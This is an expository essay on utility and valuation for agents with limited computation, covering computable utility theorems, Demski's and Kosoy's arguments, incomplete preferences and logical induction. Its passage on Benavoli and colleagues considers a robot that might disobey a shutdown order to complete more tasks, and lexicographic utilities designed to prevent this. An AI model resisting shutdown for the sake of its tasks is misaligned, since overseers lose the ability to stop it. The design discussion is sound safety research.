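A real number is computable if some program can approximate it to any precision. Fractions, the square root of 2 and pi are all computable. The program never has to produce all the digits, so an agent with limited computation could have an exact utility in the form of a program that she runs for as long as she needs.

Suppose the woman has one program that computes the value of going and another that computes the value of staying. She first runs both to within 0.1 and gets 3.2 for going and 3.1 for staying. Going is therefore worth between 3.1 and 3.3, and staying between 3.0 and 3.2, so either could be better. She then runs them to within 0.01 and gets 3.17 and 3.06. The ranges no longer overlap, so going is better. If two values differ, this procedure eventually ends, because the ranges become too narrow to overlap. If the values are equal, the ranges overlap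 at every precision and the procedure never ends. Overlap at any given precision doesn't show that the values are equal, because a difference could still appear at the next digit.

She can sometimes prove a tie in another way, as when she adds 1/3 to 2/3 and gets 1. But no program can tell, for every pair of computable numbers, whether the two are equal. For any program, let x be 1/2ⁿ if the program stops at step n and 0 if it never stops. We can compute x to any precision. To get within 1/1000, for example, we run the program for ten steps. If it stops, we know x exactly. If it doesn't, x is less than 1/1000, so 0 is close enough. A general test for whether such numbers equal 0 would let us determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

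The woman can thus confirm a strict preference, but in general she can't confirm indifference. She can still choose when she can't tell whether two options are tied or slightly different. If she approximates both values to within 0.005 and takes the option with the higher approximation, she finishes in a finite time and loses at most 0.01.

Utility can still be measured using strict preferences, although Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern all relied on indifference. If the traveller prefers Bangkok to a lottery with a 0.74 chance of Cardiff, but prefers a lottery with a 0.76 chance to Bangkok, then Bangkok's utility lies between 0.74 and 0.76. She can narrow this range as far as she likes without identifying the lottery that is exactly as good as Bangkok.

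### A computable version of the theorem

In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild builds a proof on this idea. He begins with simple gambles, which have finitely many outcomes from a fixed list and probabilities that are fractions. Simple gambles can approximate any other gamble as closely as we like. He assumes that the agent's preferences are "computable continuous". This means that if one gamble is better than another, so is every gamble close enough to the first, and likewise for worse gambles. It also means that, for any simple gamble, one program can list everything better than it and another can list everything worse. Because these lists may never end and a gamble that ties with the simple one appears on neither, the programs can rule out a tie but can't confirm one.

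Lopez-Wild proves that if the preferences are also complete and transitive, and satisfy independence and a version of the usual continuity axiom, the agent maximises the expectation of a computable utility function. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which must be computable. The calculation starts by assigning a utility of 0 to one simple gamble and 1 to a better one. A lottery that gives the better gamble with probability q, and otherwise the worse one, has a utility of q. For an outcome ranked between the two gambles, the program searches for values of q whose lotteries are worse than the outcome and values whose lotteries are better, until the gap between them is small enough. The classical proof shows that a matching q exists but provides no procedure for finding it.

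The theorem answers both whether we can represent an agent as maximising a utility that it could itself compute and whether a scientist who knows only the agent's preferences can compute a utility that fits them. *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games* (2021) mentions earlier work in which Douglas Bridges and others met obstacles to constructing utility functions from preferences. Lopez-Wild's conditions are sufficient, but he has only a partial proof that they are necessary, and this proof requires the set of outcomes to be compact in a computable sense. The theorem also places no limit on time or memory, so a utility counts as computable even if the program takes a billion years to produce one digit of it.

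The theorem assumes completeness, so there must be a fact about how the agent ranks any two gambles before any program runs. It therefore supports the idea of an exact, uncomputed value only for someone whose preferences are already settled. It also requires that nothing is ever withdrawn from the lists. In the morning the woman preferred to go, but in the evening she preferred to stay, and no single ranking can contain both preferences. The theorem covers thought that settles an open comparison, but not thought that reverses an earlier one, unless we treat her morning preference as a guess about her real ranking.

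### Utility that varies with what the agent knows

Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, does not assume that an agent can always compare two lotteries. The preferences the agent can state depend on what she has observed or computed so far. Each lottery has a function, rather than a single number, that gives its expected utility for every way the unsettled facts might be. The agent prefers one lottery to another when its function is higher in every remaining possibility.

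For example, let x be the share of the year abroad that the woman will spend lonely. Suppose a wholly lonely year is worth −5, a wholly sociable one 10, and staying 3. Going is then worth 10 − 15x. If she has worked out only that x is between 0.3 and 0.6, going is worth between 1 and 5.5, so she can't yet compare it with staying. If she narrows x to between 0.3 and 0.4, going is worth at least 4 and she prefers it. The two options are equal when x is exactly 7/15. If that is the true figure and she can only ever place x within an interval, every interval she reaches will include values that favour going and values that favour staying.

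Prasad distinguishes this inability to compare from indifference. An agent is indifferent only if she knows that no further narrowing could favour either option. She can never say conclusively that two options are not comparable, because later information might reveal a preference.

The classical theorem fails in this setting, even with suitably modified axioms, because at some stages of knowledge the agent cannot compare any two lotteries. A classical theorist would conclude that she is indifferent among them all, but Prasad's logic does not allow that inference. He restores the theorem by assuming, roughly, that at every stage the agent either prefers some lottery to another or is indifferent among them all.

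In one special case, the ranking of fixed lotteries never changes. The utility of each prize is then constant and only the probabilities vary, so every change in a lottery's value comes from belief. In the general case, the utilities of the prizes can vary too. But Prasad, like Lopez-Wild, assumes that further information never overturns an established preference.

### Demski's case against utility functions

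Lopez-Wild's computable utilities exist only for some preferences. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues that rational preferences need not have a computable utility function. He argues against a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, a utility function assigns a number to every world, and some program, given the description, can approximate that number to any precision.

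He objects partly that people care about friendship and beauty, not about the positions of particles, so the function would have to detect friendship in a list of particles. His main argument is that a program that approximates a utility to within 0.1 has to stop after reading only finitely much of the world's description, so the rest of the description can't make much difference to the utility. A computable utility function must therefore be continuous, in the sense that two worlds whose descriptions match for long enough have nearly the same utility.

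This excludes some preferences that are easy to state. In the procrastination problem, someone can press a button on any day. She gets 10 if she ever presses it and −10 if she never does. We can write each possible world as an infinite string of digits, with a 1 for the day she presses it and a 0 for every other day.

Suppose a program could approximate the utility of every such world to within 1. Given the string of all zeros, it would have to stop after reading some finite number of digits, say a thousand, and return a number near −10. If we give it the world in which she presses on day 1,001, it reads the same thousand zeros and returns the same number. But that world has utility 10, so no such program exists.

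Her preferences violate Lopez-Wild's continuity condition, which is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Pressing the button on a very late day counts as close to never pressing it, because the two strings match for so long, but the first is worth 10 and the second −10. Her preferences still satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms if she ranks gambles by their expected value, p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 20p − 10, where p is the chance that she ever presses the button.

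### Updating without a utility for every world

Demski instead works with desirabilities, which Jeffrey assigns directly to propositions. The agent then needs only a credence that she will ever press the button and a way to update that credence.

Suppose she starts with a credence of 1/2 that she will never press it, 1/4 that she will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. After n days without pressing, her credence that she ever will is 1/(2ⁿ + 1).

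| Days without pressing | Credence that she ever presses | Desirability of her situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

Each update takes a little arithmetic, and she never has to evaluate an endless string of zeros. At every stage, pressing the button is worth 10, so by these figures she would press it immediately. Her falling valuation is a revised belief, since the values 10 and −10 stay the same. Demski does not claim to solve the harder logical problem of how an agent who knows her own program should predict whether she will keep putting things off.

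The difficulty in this example depends on how it describes worlds. If we recognised just two worlds, "she presses at some point" and "she never presses", the utility function would be trivial to compute. But a theory of how she learns also needs the daily record, because on any given day she can observe only whether she has pressed the button yet.

### Kosoy's reply

In a review of the post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that utility should not have to be a function of microscopic physics but doubts that Jeffrey's framework makes uncomputable utilities manageable. Demski's example works because the credences have a convenient pattern, and Kosoy gives a counterexample with a different pattern.

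A program now determines when the button goes down. The program is chosen at random, by flipping a fair coin for each binary digit until the digits form a complete program. The button goes down on day n if the program stops after n steps. We can calculate the chance that this happens on or before any given day by running every program short enough to have stopped by then. But the chance that the button ever goes down is the chance that a random program ever stops, which is known as Chaitin's constant and is not computable.

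To see why, suppose we knew its first n binary digits. We could run all programs side by side until those that had stopped accounted for at least that much probability. Any program of n digits or fewer that was still running would never stop, because stopping would add at least 1/2ⁿ to the total and push it above the true value. We would then know which of these programs stop. Being able to do this for every n would contradict Turing's result.

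The agent can still put bounds on her valuation. If the programs that have stopped so far have a combined probability of 0.3, her situation is worth at least 20 × 0.3 − 10 = −4. If she has proved that programs with a combined probability of 0.1 will never stop, it is worth at most 20 × 0.9 − 10 = 8. As more programs stop, the lower bound rises towards the exact value. If some method also brought the upper bound down towards the exact value, she could compute that value, which is impossible. So the two bounds will never converge, whatever method of proof she programs.

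Kosoy also asks whether we need uncomputable utilities, since theorists don't yet fully understand agents with computable ones. Another drawback of preferences with this kind of discontinuity is that the agent may have no best option. For example, if pressing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth −10, each day is a better time to press it than the day before.

Demski shows that an agent can sometimes compute the expected utilities she needs even when no program can compute the utility of every world. Kosoy shows that this is not always possible, even if a program can compute the probability of every finite sequence of events. We cannot tell from either argument how often ordinary preferences resemble one example or the other. Demski would replace the utility function with a logically uncertain variable whose estimates need only be hard to exploit, but Kosoy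 is not convinced that this would solve the problem.

### Intervals and sets of utility functions

The bounds of −4 and 8 suggest that we could describe an unfinished valuation by an interval. Suppose the woman has established that going abroad is worth between 2 and 6, and that staying is worth exactly 3. She has no preference yet, but if she narrows the interval to between 3.5 and 4.5, she prefers to go.

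Intervals lose information when two options depend on the same unknowns. Suppose her employer adds a moving allowance worth 0.1 to her. The year is then worth between 2.1 and 6.1, compared with between 2 and 6 without the allowance. These intervals overlap almost entirely, so by themselves they give her no reason to prefer the year with the allowance. But she should prefer it, because the allowance adds 0.1 whatever the year turns out to be worth.

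A set of utility functions avoids this problem because each comparison of two options uses one function at a time. If the woman has listened to both her aunt and her brother and finds neither outlook more convincing, one function in the set reflects the aunt's outlook and the other reflects the brother's.

| | Staying | Going | Going with the allowance | Half a year abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
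| Aunt's outlook | 3 | 8 | 8.1 | 6 |
| Brother's outlook | 3 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

Both functions rank going with the allowance above going without it, so she prefers going with it. They rank going and staying differently, so she has no preference between those two. Because her preferences are incomplete, no single utility function can represent them.

She then needs a rule for choosing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes two. The first rejects an option only if some other option beats it on every function. If the choice is between staying, going without the allowance and half a year abroad, this rule permits all three. The second permits only options that come first on at least one function, which excludes the half year. That seems harsh, because the half year is a compromise that can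 have the highest weighted value. If she gave the aunt's outlook a weight of 0.3 and the brother's 0.7, the half year would be worth 3.55, compared with 3.1 for the full year and 3 for staying.

### What a small bonus shows

The allowance also distinguishes indifference from an unresolved comparison. If the woman were indifferent between going and staying, adding any bonus she cared about, such as the allowance, would make her prefer going. If she still has no preference after the employer offers it, she was not indifferent before. She still has no preference in both the interval case, since 2.1 to 6.1 still includes 3, and the case with two outlooks.

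The test does not show why the comparison is unresolved. Benavoli and colleagues describe an agent who has one utility function but can't distinguish options whose values differ by less than some threshold. If her threshold is 0.5, and going and staying are both worth 3 to her, an allowance worth 0.1 still leaves her with no preference. They count this as a limit on her ability to tell options apart, and reserve "incomparability" proper for conflicts between several utility functions.

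More thought can sometimes tell these cases apart. Suppose going and staying have equal, computable values. Without the allowance, the woman could calculate for ever without confirming the tie. With the allowance, the values differ by 0.1, and she will detect the difference once her approximations are precise enough. Extra time would not help a person with a fixed threshold in this way. In Kosoy's example, more calculation narrows the gap but never closes it, so it can settle a comparison with a sure amount only if that amount falls outside the gap that remains.

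If the woman has two outlooks, greater precision makes no difference, because the 8 and the 1 are already exact. She needs a weight for each outlook, and neither function supplies one. If thinking leads her to settle on weights, she has probably formed a preference that her existing desires didn't determine. Calling this a better estimate assumes that there was already a fact about which weights were right for her.

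She may not be able to tell which situation she is in. After a long evening without reaching a decision, she might find a decisive consideration in another hour of thought, or nothing.

### The 2025 argument for incomplete preferences

Benavoli and colleagues argue that a machine designed to help people must allow for incomplete preferences. They study a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences and has to learn them from her choices. The robot can act on its own judgement, do nothing, or defer to her.

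Suppose someone repeatedly asks the woman whether she will go or stay, and she must choose each time. Benavoli and colleagues propose that a person in her position picks a weight for each outlook, and that the weight varies slightly between occasions. If she gives the aunt's outlook a weight of w, going is worth 8w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 + 7w, so she goes when w is above 2/7, or about 0.286. She goes at a weight of 0.3 and stays at 0.25. An observer who assumes she has one utility function will attribute the reversal to error. A robot that was certain it knew that function, and regarded her as prone to error, would have no incentive to defer to her.

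The model adds another possible explanation for why the woman changed her mind that evening about going abroad. Her beliefs and both of her utility functions could have stayed the same while the weights shifted by a few hundredths. It would then be misleading to say that she had corrected an estimate or come to care about different things.

The model is less effective, however, as an argument against complete preferences, because it assumes that people have several utility functions and then shows what goes wrong if an observer assumes they have one. It also has little bearing on limited computation, which the paper treats, like the threshold, as a limit on rationality rather than a source of real incomparability. The paper's positive result is also weaker when preferences are incomplete. A robot that is uncertain about a rational person's utility always does best to defer if that person's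 preferences are complete, but if they are incomplete, the paper proves only that no other action beats deferring on every utility function, and the same may be true of the alternatives.

### Values that no amount of another value can outweigh

Benavoli and colleagues also reject continuity. Their example is a robot that should shut down when told to, however much it could achieve by carrying on. Suppose each task is worth at most 10. A bonus of 11 for obeying would outweigh any single task, but if the robot could complete k tasks by disobeying, the bonus would have to exceed 10k, and there may be no limit on k. An infinite bonus would not help, because an obedient robot's total would be infinite whether it did a task worth 3 or one worth 7, so it could not compare them.

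They propose a lexicographic utility, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. Each option gets a pair of numbers, the first for obedience and the second for the tasks. The robot compares the first numbers, and compares the second only if the first are equal. Utilities like this are called non-Archimedean, because no amount of the lesser value adds up to the greater one.

Such preferences violate continuity. Let A be obeying with a task worth 7, B obeying with a task worth 3, and C disobeying with tasks worth 100. B ranks between A and C, but no lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Any chance of C, however small, lowers the first number and makes the lottery worse than B. If there is no chance of C, the lottery is just A, which is better than B.

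If the chance of obeying can take any value between 0 and 1, no real-valued function can represent even the order of the options. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) cites a condition proved by Gérard Debreu. When there are uncountably many options, a real-valued utility exists only if some countable set of them is spread densely enough through the ranking. Here, a utility function would have to give each chance of obeying its own interval of the number line, to separate a task worth 3 from one worth 7. This is impossible because there are uncountably many chances, and the number line has room for only countably many non-overlapping intervals.

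An unlimited number of tasks does not by itself rule out real-valued utility, though. Let T be the total value of the tasks, starting from 0. If the robot values them at T/(1 + T), which is always less than 1, a bonus of 1 for obeying outweighs any number of tasks. This gives the same ranking as the lexicographic utility when outcomes are certain, but the rankings can differ when there is risk. The robot with the bonus would accept a 1 percent chance of disobeying to raise the task's value from 3 to 7, because the expected loss is 0.01 and the gain is 0.125. It would also become very cautious about gambles over large numbers of tasks. The lexicographic robot would refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance of disobeying. A designer may want that for shutdown, but Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against killing, ranked in the same way, could stop the robot from driving a car.

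Lexicographic utilities are also difficult for an agent with limited computation, because it must confirm a tie in the first number before it can consider the second. In the shutdown model the first number is either 0 or 1, so a tie is easy to confirm. If the first number is a probability that the robot has to compute, the robot may calculate forever without confirming that two probabilities are equal, and so never consider the tasks.

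The robot could treat differences in the chance of obeying as ties when they are small, say less than 0.01, but then its preferences may form a cycle.

| | Chance of obeying | Value of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.980 | 9 |
| B | 0.986 | 6 |
| C | 0.992 | 3 |

The agent treats A and B as tied on obedience and prefers A for its tasks. It prefers B to C for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.012 on obedience, so it prefers C to A, and its preferences are not transitive.

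## Logical induction as a model of valuation under continuing computation

If the woman knows only that going abroad is worth between 2 and 6, she may have to decide before she can narrow the interval, and she can't tell from the interval which figure to act on. Halpern and Pass's programs don't help, because they produce no valuation until they stop. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a reasoner that can give a credence on any question every day and revises these credences as it computes. We can build valuations out of them.

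### A market in sentences

Each day, the reasoner sets prices between 0 and 1 for sentences in a formal language, such as "the millionth digit of pi is a 7" or "this program stops". A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.1 represents a credence of 10%. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds proved sentences to a list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

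A world is plausible on a given day if it makes every sentence on the list true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many plausible worlds are logically impossible, and the reasoner rules these out as the list grows. The personally possible worlds in Pettigrew's version of Hacking's reply can be logically impossible too.

A trader is a program that reads these prices up to the present day and places orders to buy or sell shares. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how much it can lose in any plausible world but no limit to how much it can gain.

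Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent 4.5 by day 9, and in some plausible worlds all its shares are worthless. From day 10, each share is worth 1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 0.5 a day indefinitely and exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the list contains "A or B", but neither A nor B has a proof. If A costs 0.2 and B costs 0.3, the trader can buy one share of each for 0.5, and the pair is worth at least 1 in every plausible world.

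A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader can exploit it. The criterion is weaker than the usual ban on Dutch books because it disregards bets that no efficient program could find and allows losses as long as no trader's winnings grow without limit. The owner of the ticket on pi can therefore lose her 10 without violating the criterion.

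### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove by construction that a program can meet the criterion. Their program lists all efficient traders by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit and cutting off any that exceeds its limit. On day n it considers only the first n traders.

The program then makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. It scales down each copy's orders so that a copy with budget b can never be down by more than b in any plausible world. Finally, it merges all the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. With these weights, the copies together can never be down by more than 2. But if any efficient trader could win without limit, some copy of it would too, and so would the merged trader, although more slowly.

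The program now only has to stop the merged trader from exploiting the market. It looks for prices at which the merged trader either doesn't trade or buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, since such trades can't make a profit. A close approximation to these prices limits the merged trader's gain on day n to 1/2ⁿ, so its total gain never exceeds 1. Therefore neither the merged trader nor any efficient trader can exploit the market.

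Such prices are certain to exist only because traders must adjust their orders continuously as prices change. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. It is worth buying below 0.5, because it is then true, and worth selling at any other price, because it is then false. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, no price would stop it from trading. But a trader whose orders change continuously must neither buy nor sell at some price in between. Over a series of such sentences, a logical inductor's prices converge to 0.5.

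### What the criterion guarantees

The price of every sentence converges, because a trader could exploit endless swings, just as the bookmaker does in Demski's argument against endless changes of mind. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and refutable sentences at 0.

A reasoner could easily get the price of every theorem to 1 eventually by pricing every sentence at 0 and raising the price to 1 when a proof appeared. Logical inductors also assign reasonable prices before the proofs appear. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. We can prove it for any particular input by running the program, which may take years. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price on day n of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches 1 as n grows, however slow the program is. Otherwise, a trader could keep making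 a profit by buying these sentences cheaply and waiting for the proofs. The prices of the three possible outputs also eventually add up to about 1, even while the market cannot yet predict which output is right.

If no efficient method can find a pattern in which statements of a sequence are true, their prices approach the overall frequency of true ones. For a sequence of digits of pi too remote for any such method to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1. Hacking's standard allows the ticket's owner any credence in a single statement of this kind, but under the new criterion a reasoner can't keep giving 0.6 to one such statement after another.

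Logical inductors also come to satisfy a form of Reflection. In the long run, the price of a sentence today is close to today's estimate of its price on a chosen later day. A version for quantities resembles the deference test. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that values a series of bundles of goods. If the reasoner supposes that it will later value a bundle above 0.7, the value it gives the bundle now, on that supposition, approaches the average later value it expects on the same supposition. If that average is 0.8, the present value is also about 0.8, so the reasoner defers to its later valuation as the donor defers to a day's thought about the forest.

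Deference to later prices fails in one kind of case. Take a sentence that is true exactly when its price on a certain later day is below 0.5. On the supposition that the later price will be exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the reasoner should now price it close to 0 instead of copying the later price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore guarantee trust only when the supposition about the later price is slightly blurred. If the reasoner supposes that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, it can reasonably give the sentence a credence of about 0.5. Logical induction thus weakens the strong self-trust that Demski considered slightly too demanding.

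These results hold in the long run and guarantee nothing about a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one however we change its prices on a finite number of days, even if we set every price to 0 on day 23. The criterion therefore can't show whether a single change of valuation, such as the woman's change of mind in one evening, was a mistake or an improvement.

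### Time and undecidable questions

There is also no computable limit on how long the reasoner may take to get things right. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were provable. We could then decide whether any sentence was provable by searching in parallel for a proof and for a margin whose predicted day is followed by a price outside it. A provable sentence would eventually yield a proof. The price of an unprovable sentence converges to something below 1, so it would eventually fall outside some small enough margin. But no program can decide in general what is provable, so this program can't exist.

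*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for particular tasks. Garrabrant and colleagues don't offer their algorithm for practical use. The algorithm also has no way to select which questions to work on, so it leaves open Savage's question about when thinking is worth the effort.

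The proof relied on the fact that an unprovable sentence's price can't converge to 1. Similarly, the price of a sentence that can't be disproved can't converge to 0. If it did, a trader could buy one share for at most 1/2, another for at most 1/4, and so on. The trader would spend no more than 1 in total but collect an unlimited number of shares, and there would always be a plausible world in which all of them paid out.

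The price of an undecidable sentence therefore converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, whether or not it is true. The consistency of arithmetic is an example. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction" approaches 1. But the price of the general claim that arithmetic is consistent stays below 1 even in the limit.

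Some failure of this kind is unavoidable. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a result by Will Sawin and Demski that no program can even approximate credences that are at least weakly coherent, avoid certainty about undecidable claims, and approach 1 for a general claim as its instances are confirmed. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) also concerns the limits of computable inductive logics.

This matters for valuations when the outcome depends on an undecidable question. In the button example, the agent gets 10 if she ever presses the button and −10 if she never does. Suppose she never will, but she can't prove it, and the price of "she presses it some day" settles at 0.2. Her valuation then settles at 20 × 0.2 − 10 = −6, and more computation will not correct it to −10, which is what it should be by her own utilities.

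### Estimating a quantity

To turn prices into valuations, Garrabrant and colleagues use logically uncertain variables. Such a variable is a formula that, according to the axioms, exactly one number satisfies. An example is "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, and 0 otherwise". For a variable U between 0 and 1, the estimate on day n is the average of n prices:

estimate of U = (1/n) · [price of "U > 0" + price of "U > 1/n" + ... + price of "U > (n − 1)/n"]

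The larger U is, the more of these sentences are true, so a higher average means a higher estimate.

Let U be the share of the year abroad that the woman will not spend lonely, as computed by a long program from things she already knows. As before, a wholly sociable year is worth 10, a wholly lonely one −5, and staying 3, so going is worth 15U − 5. On day 4 she averages four prices. The next table keeps the same four sentences on later days so that its columns are comparable.

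| | Day 4 | After more computation | After the program outputs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of "U > 0" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Price of "U > 1/4" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Price of "U > 1/2" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Price of "U > 3/4" | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Estimate of U | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of going | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On day 4, the estimate is 2.4/4 = 0.6 and going is worth 4, so she prefers to go. Further computation lowers three of the prices. The estimate drops to 2/4 = 0.5 and going is worth 2.5, so she now prefers to stay.

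In the last column she knows that U is 0.4, which makes going worth 1, but the formula still gives 0.5 because it can't distinguish 0.4 from 0.5 with only four sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues reduce this rounding error by adding one sentence a day, and with 100 sentences the estimate would be 0.4. A small change in an estimate may therefore come from the finer scale alone.

An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1. Multiplying the lower end of each interval by the price of "U is in this interval" and adding up the results can give a total above 1, because the reasoner may set high prices for several intervals at once before it has worked out that U has only one value. If "between 1/2 and 3/4" and "above 3/4" are both priced at 0.9, these two alone contribute 0.45 + 0.675 = 1.125, although U can't exceed 1.

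The long-run guarantees also hold for these estimates. They converge, and the estimate of a sum approaches the sum of the estimates. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that, for sequences of variables whose values the axioms determine, the average error, or bias, keeps returning close to 0, and if it converges, it converges to 0.

### When every movement is a revised estimate

In the table, the woman's drop from 4 to 2.5 is a revised belief, because the program's output was fixed from the start and the values of 10 and −5 never changed. The same holds whenever a formula defines the variable and the axioms settle its value. A revision may still make the estimate worse. If the program's output had been 0.6, her first estimate would have been exactly right, and the evening's computation would have made her estimate less accurate.

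The result depends on holding the formula fixed. Suppose instead that her estimate of U stays at 0.6 and she comes to mind loneliness more, so that a wholly lonely year is worth −8.75 to her. Going is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8.75) = 2.5, the same as before, but this time the formula for the value of going has changed because her taste has. Logical induction therefore lets us state the difference between the two explanations precisely. If she revised a belief, the prices changed and the formula stayed the same, and if her preferences changed, the reverse happened. But it provides no test of which one happened. The modeller assumes the fixed formula, just as Stigler and Becker assume stable tastes.

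We could try to cover both cases with a larger formula, such as "how much she would value going after full reflection". This formula would define a logically uncertain variable only if exactly one number satisfied it. If her conclusion depends on whether her aunt or her brother speaks first, two numbers fit the formula equally well, and it would need to specify who speaks first.

The interpretation works best when the formula comes from something other than the agent's attitudes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies logical induction to a program that has to predict whether another program will cooperate with it. Some simpler programs search for a proof that the other will cooperate and get only a yes or a no within the time allowed. A logical inductor can assign a probability to cooperation while the search continues. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 to the first program and refusal is worth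 0. If the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the expected value of the encounter falls from 7 to 4. This is a revised belief, because the other program's code determines what it will do.

### Utility without a function

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski proposes that an agent needs no function from worlds to utilities. Its utility is a logically uncertain variable, and it can update its expectations in any way that does not make them too easy to exploit. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, and easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

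Demski drops the requirement that utility be computable, but if an informative formula defines the variable, the estimates are still estimates of a definite value. For example, "10 if she ever presses the button, and −10 otherwise" has exactly one value, which we can rescale to lie between 0 and 1.

If the axioms settle whether she presses the button, her estimates converge to the true value. Otherwise they converge to an average over the worlds that the axioms allow, weighted by the limiting prices. The criterion does not fix these weights, so one logical inductor might settle at −6 and another at −2. We can still call these figures estimates, because she either presses the button or doesn't, but the reasoner may never correct them. Demski accepts that, where delay has some benefit, an agent of this kind could put off pressing the button for ever while still believing that it would probably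 stop delaying. He compares this belief to a belief in non-standard numbers, which is also logically consistent.

The definition of a logically uncertain variable also covers variables that the axioms barely constrain. Suppose we add a name, c, to the language, and an axiom saying only that c is a number between 0 and 1. Exactly one number is equal to c, so c qualifies, although the axioms don't determine which number it is. If the value of going abroad were a variable like this, its estimates would still converge, because otherwise a trader could profit from their endless swings. But no theorem would bear on their limit, which would depend on details of the algorithm, such as the order in which it lists the traders.

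"Estimate" is a poor word for each day's figure in this case. The figure still predicts later figures, but so did the woman's forecast of 4.5 when she didn't know which relative would speak first. That forecast indicated where her valuation was likely to end up, but gave her no reason to think the final valuation would be right.

Some changes would still be corrections. Suppose she values going at 0.6 and going with the moving allowance at 0.55, although the allowance can only make the year better. A trader could profit from the difference, so she improves her valuations by removing it, whatever c is. But if her valuations of going with and without the allowance both fell by 0.1 while her valuation of staying remained the same, we could not tell from coherence whether the change was an improvement.

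An agent could give c more content by learning things about it, such as the sentence "c is greater than 1/2". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on further sentences consistent with the axioms produces another logical inductor. The agent's figures for c would then be estimates of something that evidence could bear on. But someone would have to specify what kind of experience or judgement justifies adding such a sentence. Kosoy makes a similar complaint in a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, arguing that a complete proposal would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirability, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well.

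### Valuations judged by reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) connects an agent's valuations to the rewards it receives. The agent faces a series of decisions and chooses among hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward. The predicted reward serves as a bid for control of the agent's choice. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high reward prove accurate.

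Suppose one hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.9 each time, but following it yields only 0.3 on average, while another predicts 0.6 and following it yields 0.6. If these are the only two hypotheses, the agent will come to rely on the second, though it must still test the first occasionally. The 0.9 was a mistaken valuation because the agent received less than the first hypothesis predicted.

In logical induction, a trader can succeed by finding inconsistent prices without knowing anything about the subject, whereas a hypothesis in the newer theory has to deliver rewards. If the value of going abroad were the undefined number c, no theorem could show that 0.6 was too high, but a series of disappointing years abroad could. A valuation can therefore again be called an estimate, in this case of the reward that an option will bring.

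However, the guarantee depends on repetition, and the woman will decide about her year abroad only once. A hypothesis that covered many moves, jobs and holidays could build up a track record, but someone would have to judge whether those cases were similar enough to this decision to be informative.

Repetition may also leave the outcome undetermined. One of the theory's aims is to deal with environments that contain a description of the agent, as when other players predict what it will do. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies their agents can converge to in such interactions. Folk theorems typically show that many patterns of behaviour can be stable.

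The theory also takes rewards as given. Suppose the woman takes a series of short postings abroad, and they bring her less reward than a hypothesis predicted. She may have misjudged from the start how much she would enjoy them, or she may have enjoyed the first few and then come to dislike being away. In either case the hypothesis overestimated the reward, and she should stop following it. The record of rewards might show that her enjoyment declined, but it wouldn't show whether the postings had become lonelier or she had come to mind loneliness more.

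## Experiments that measure valuations before and after thought

Leonard Savage once reversed a preference of his own without learning anything new about his options. In May 1952 he was in Paris to present the theory that became *The Foundations of Statistics*. During a lunch break, Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices. Savage later wrote about the reversal, describing the choices with these dollar amounts.

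| | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
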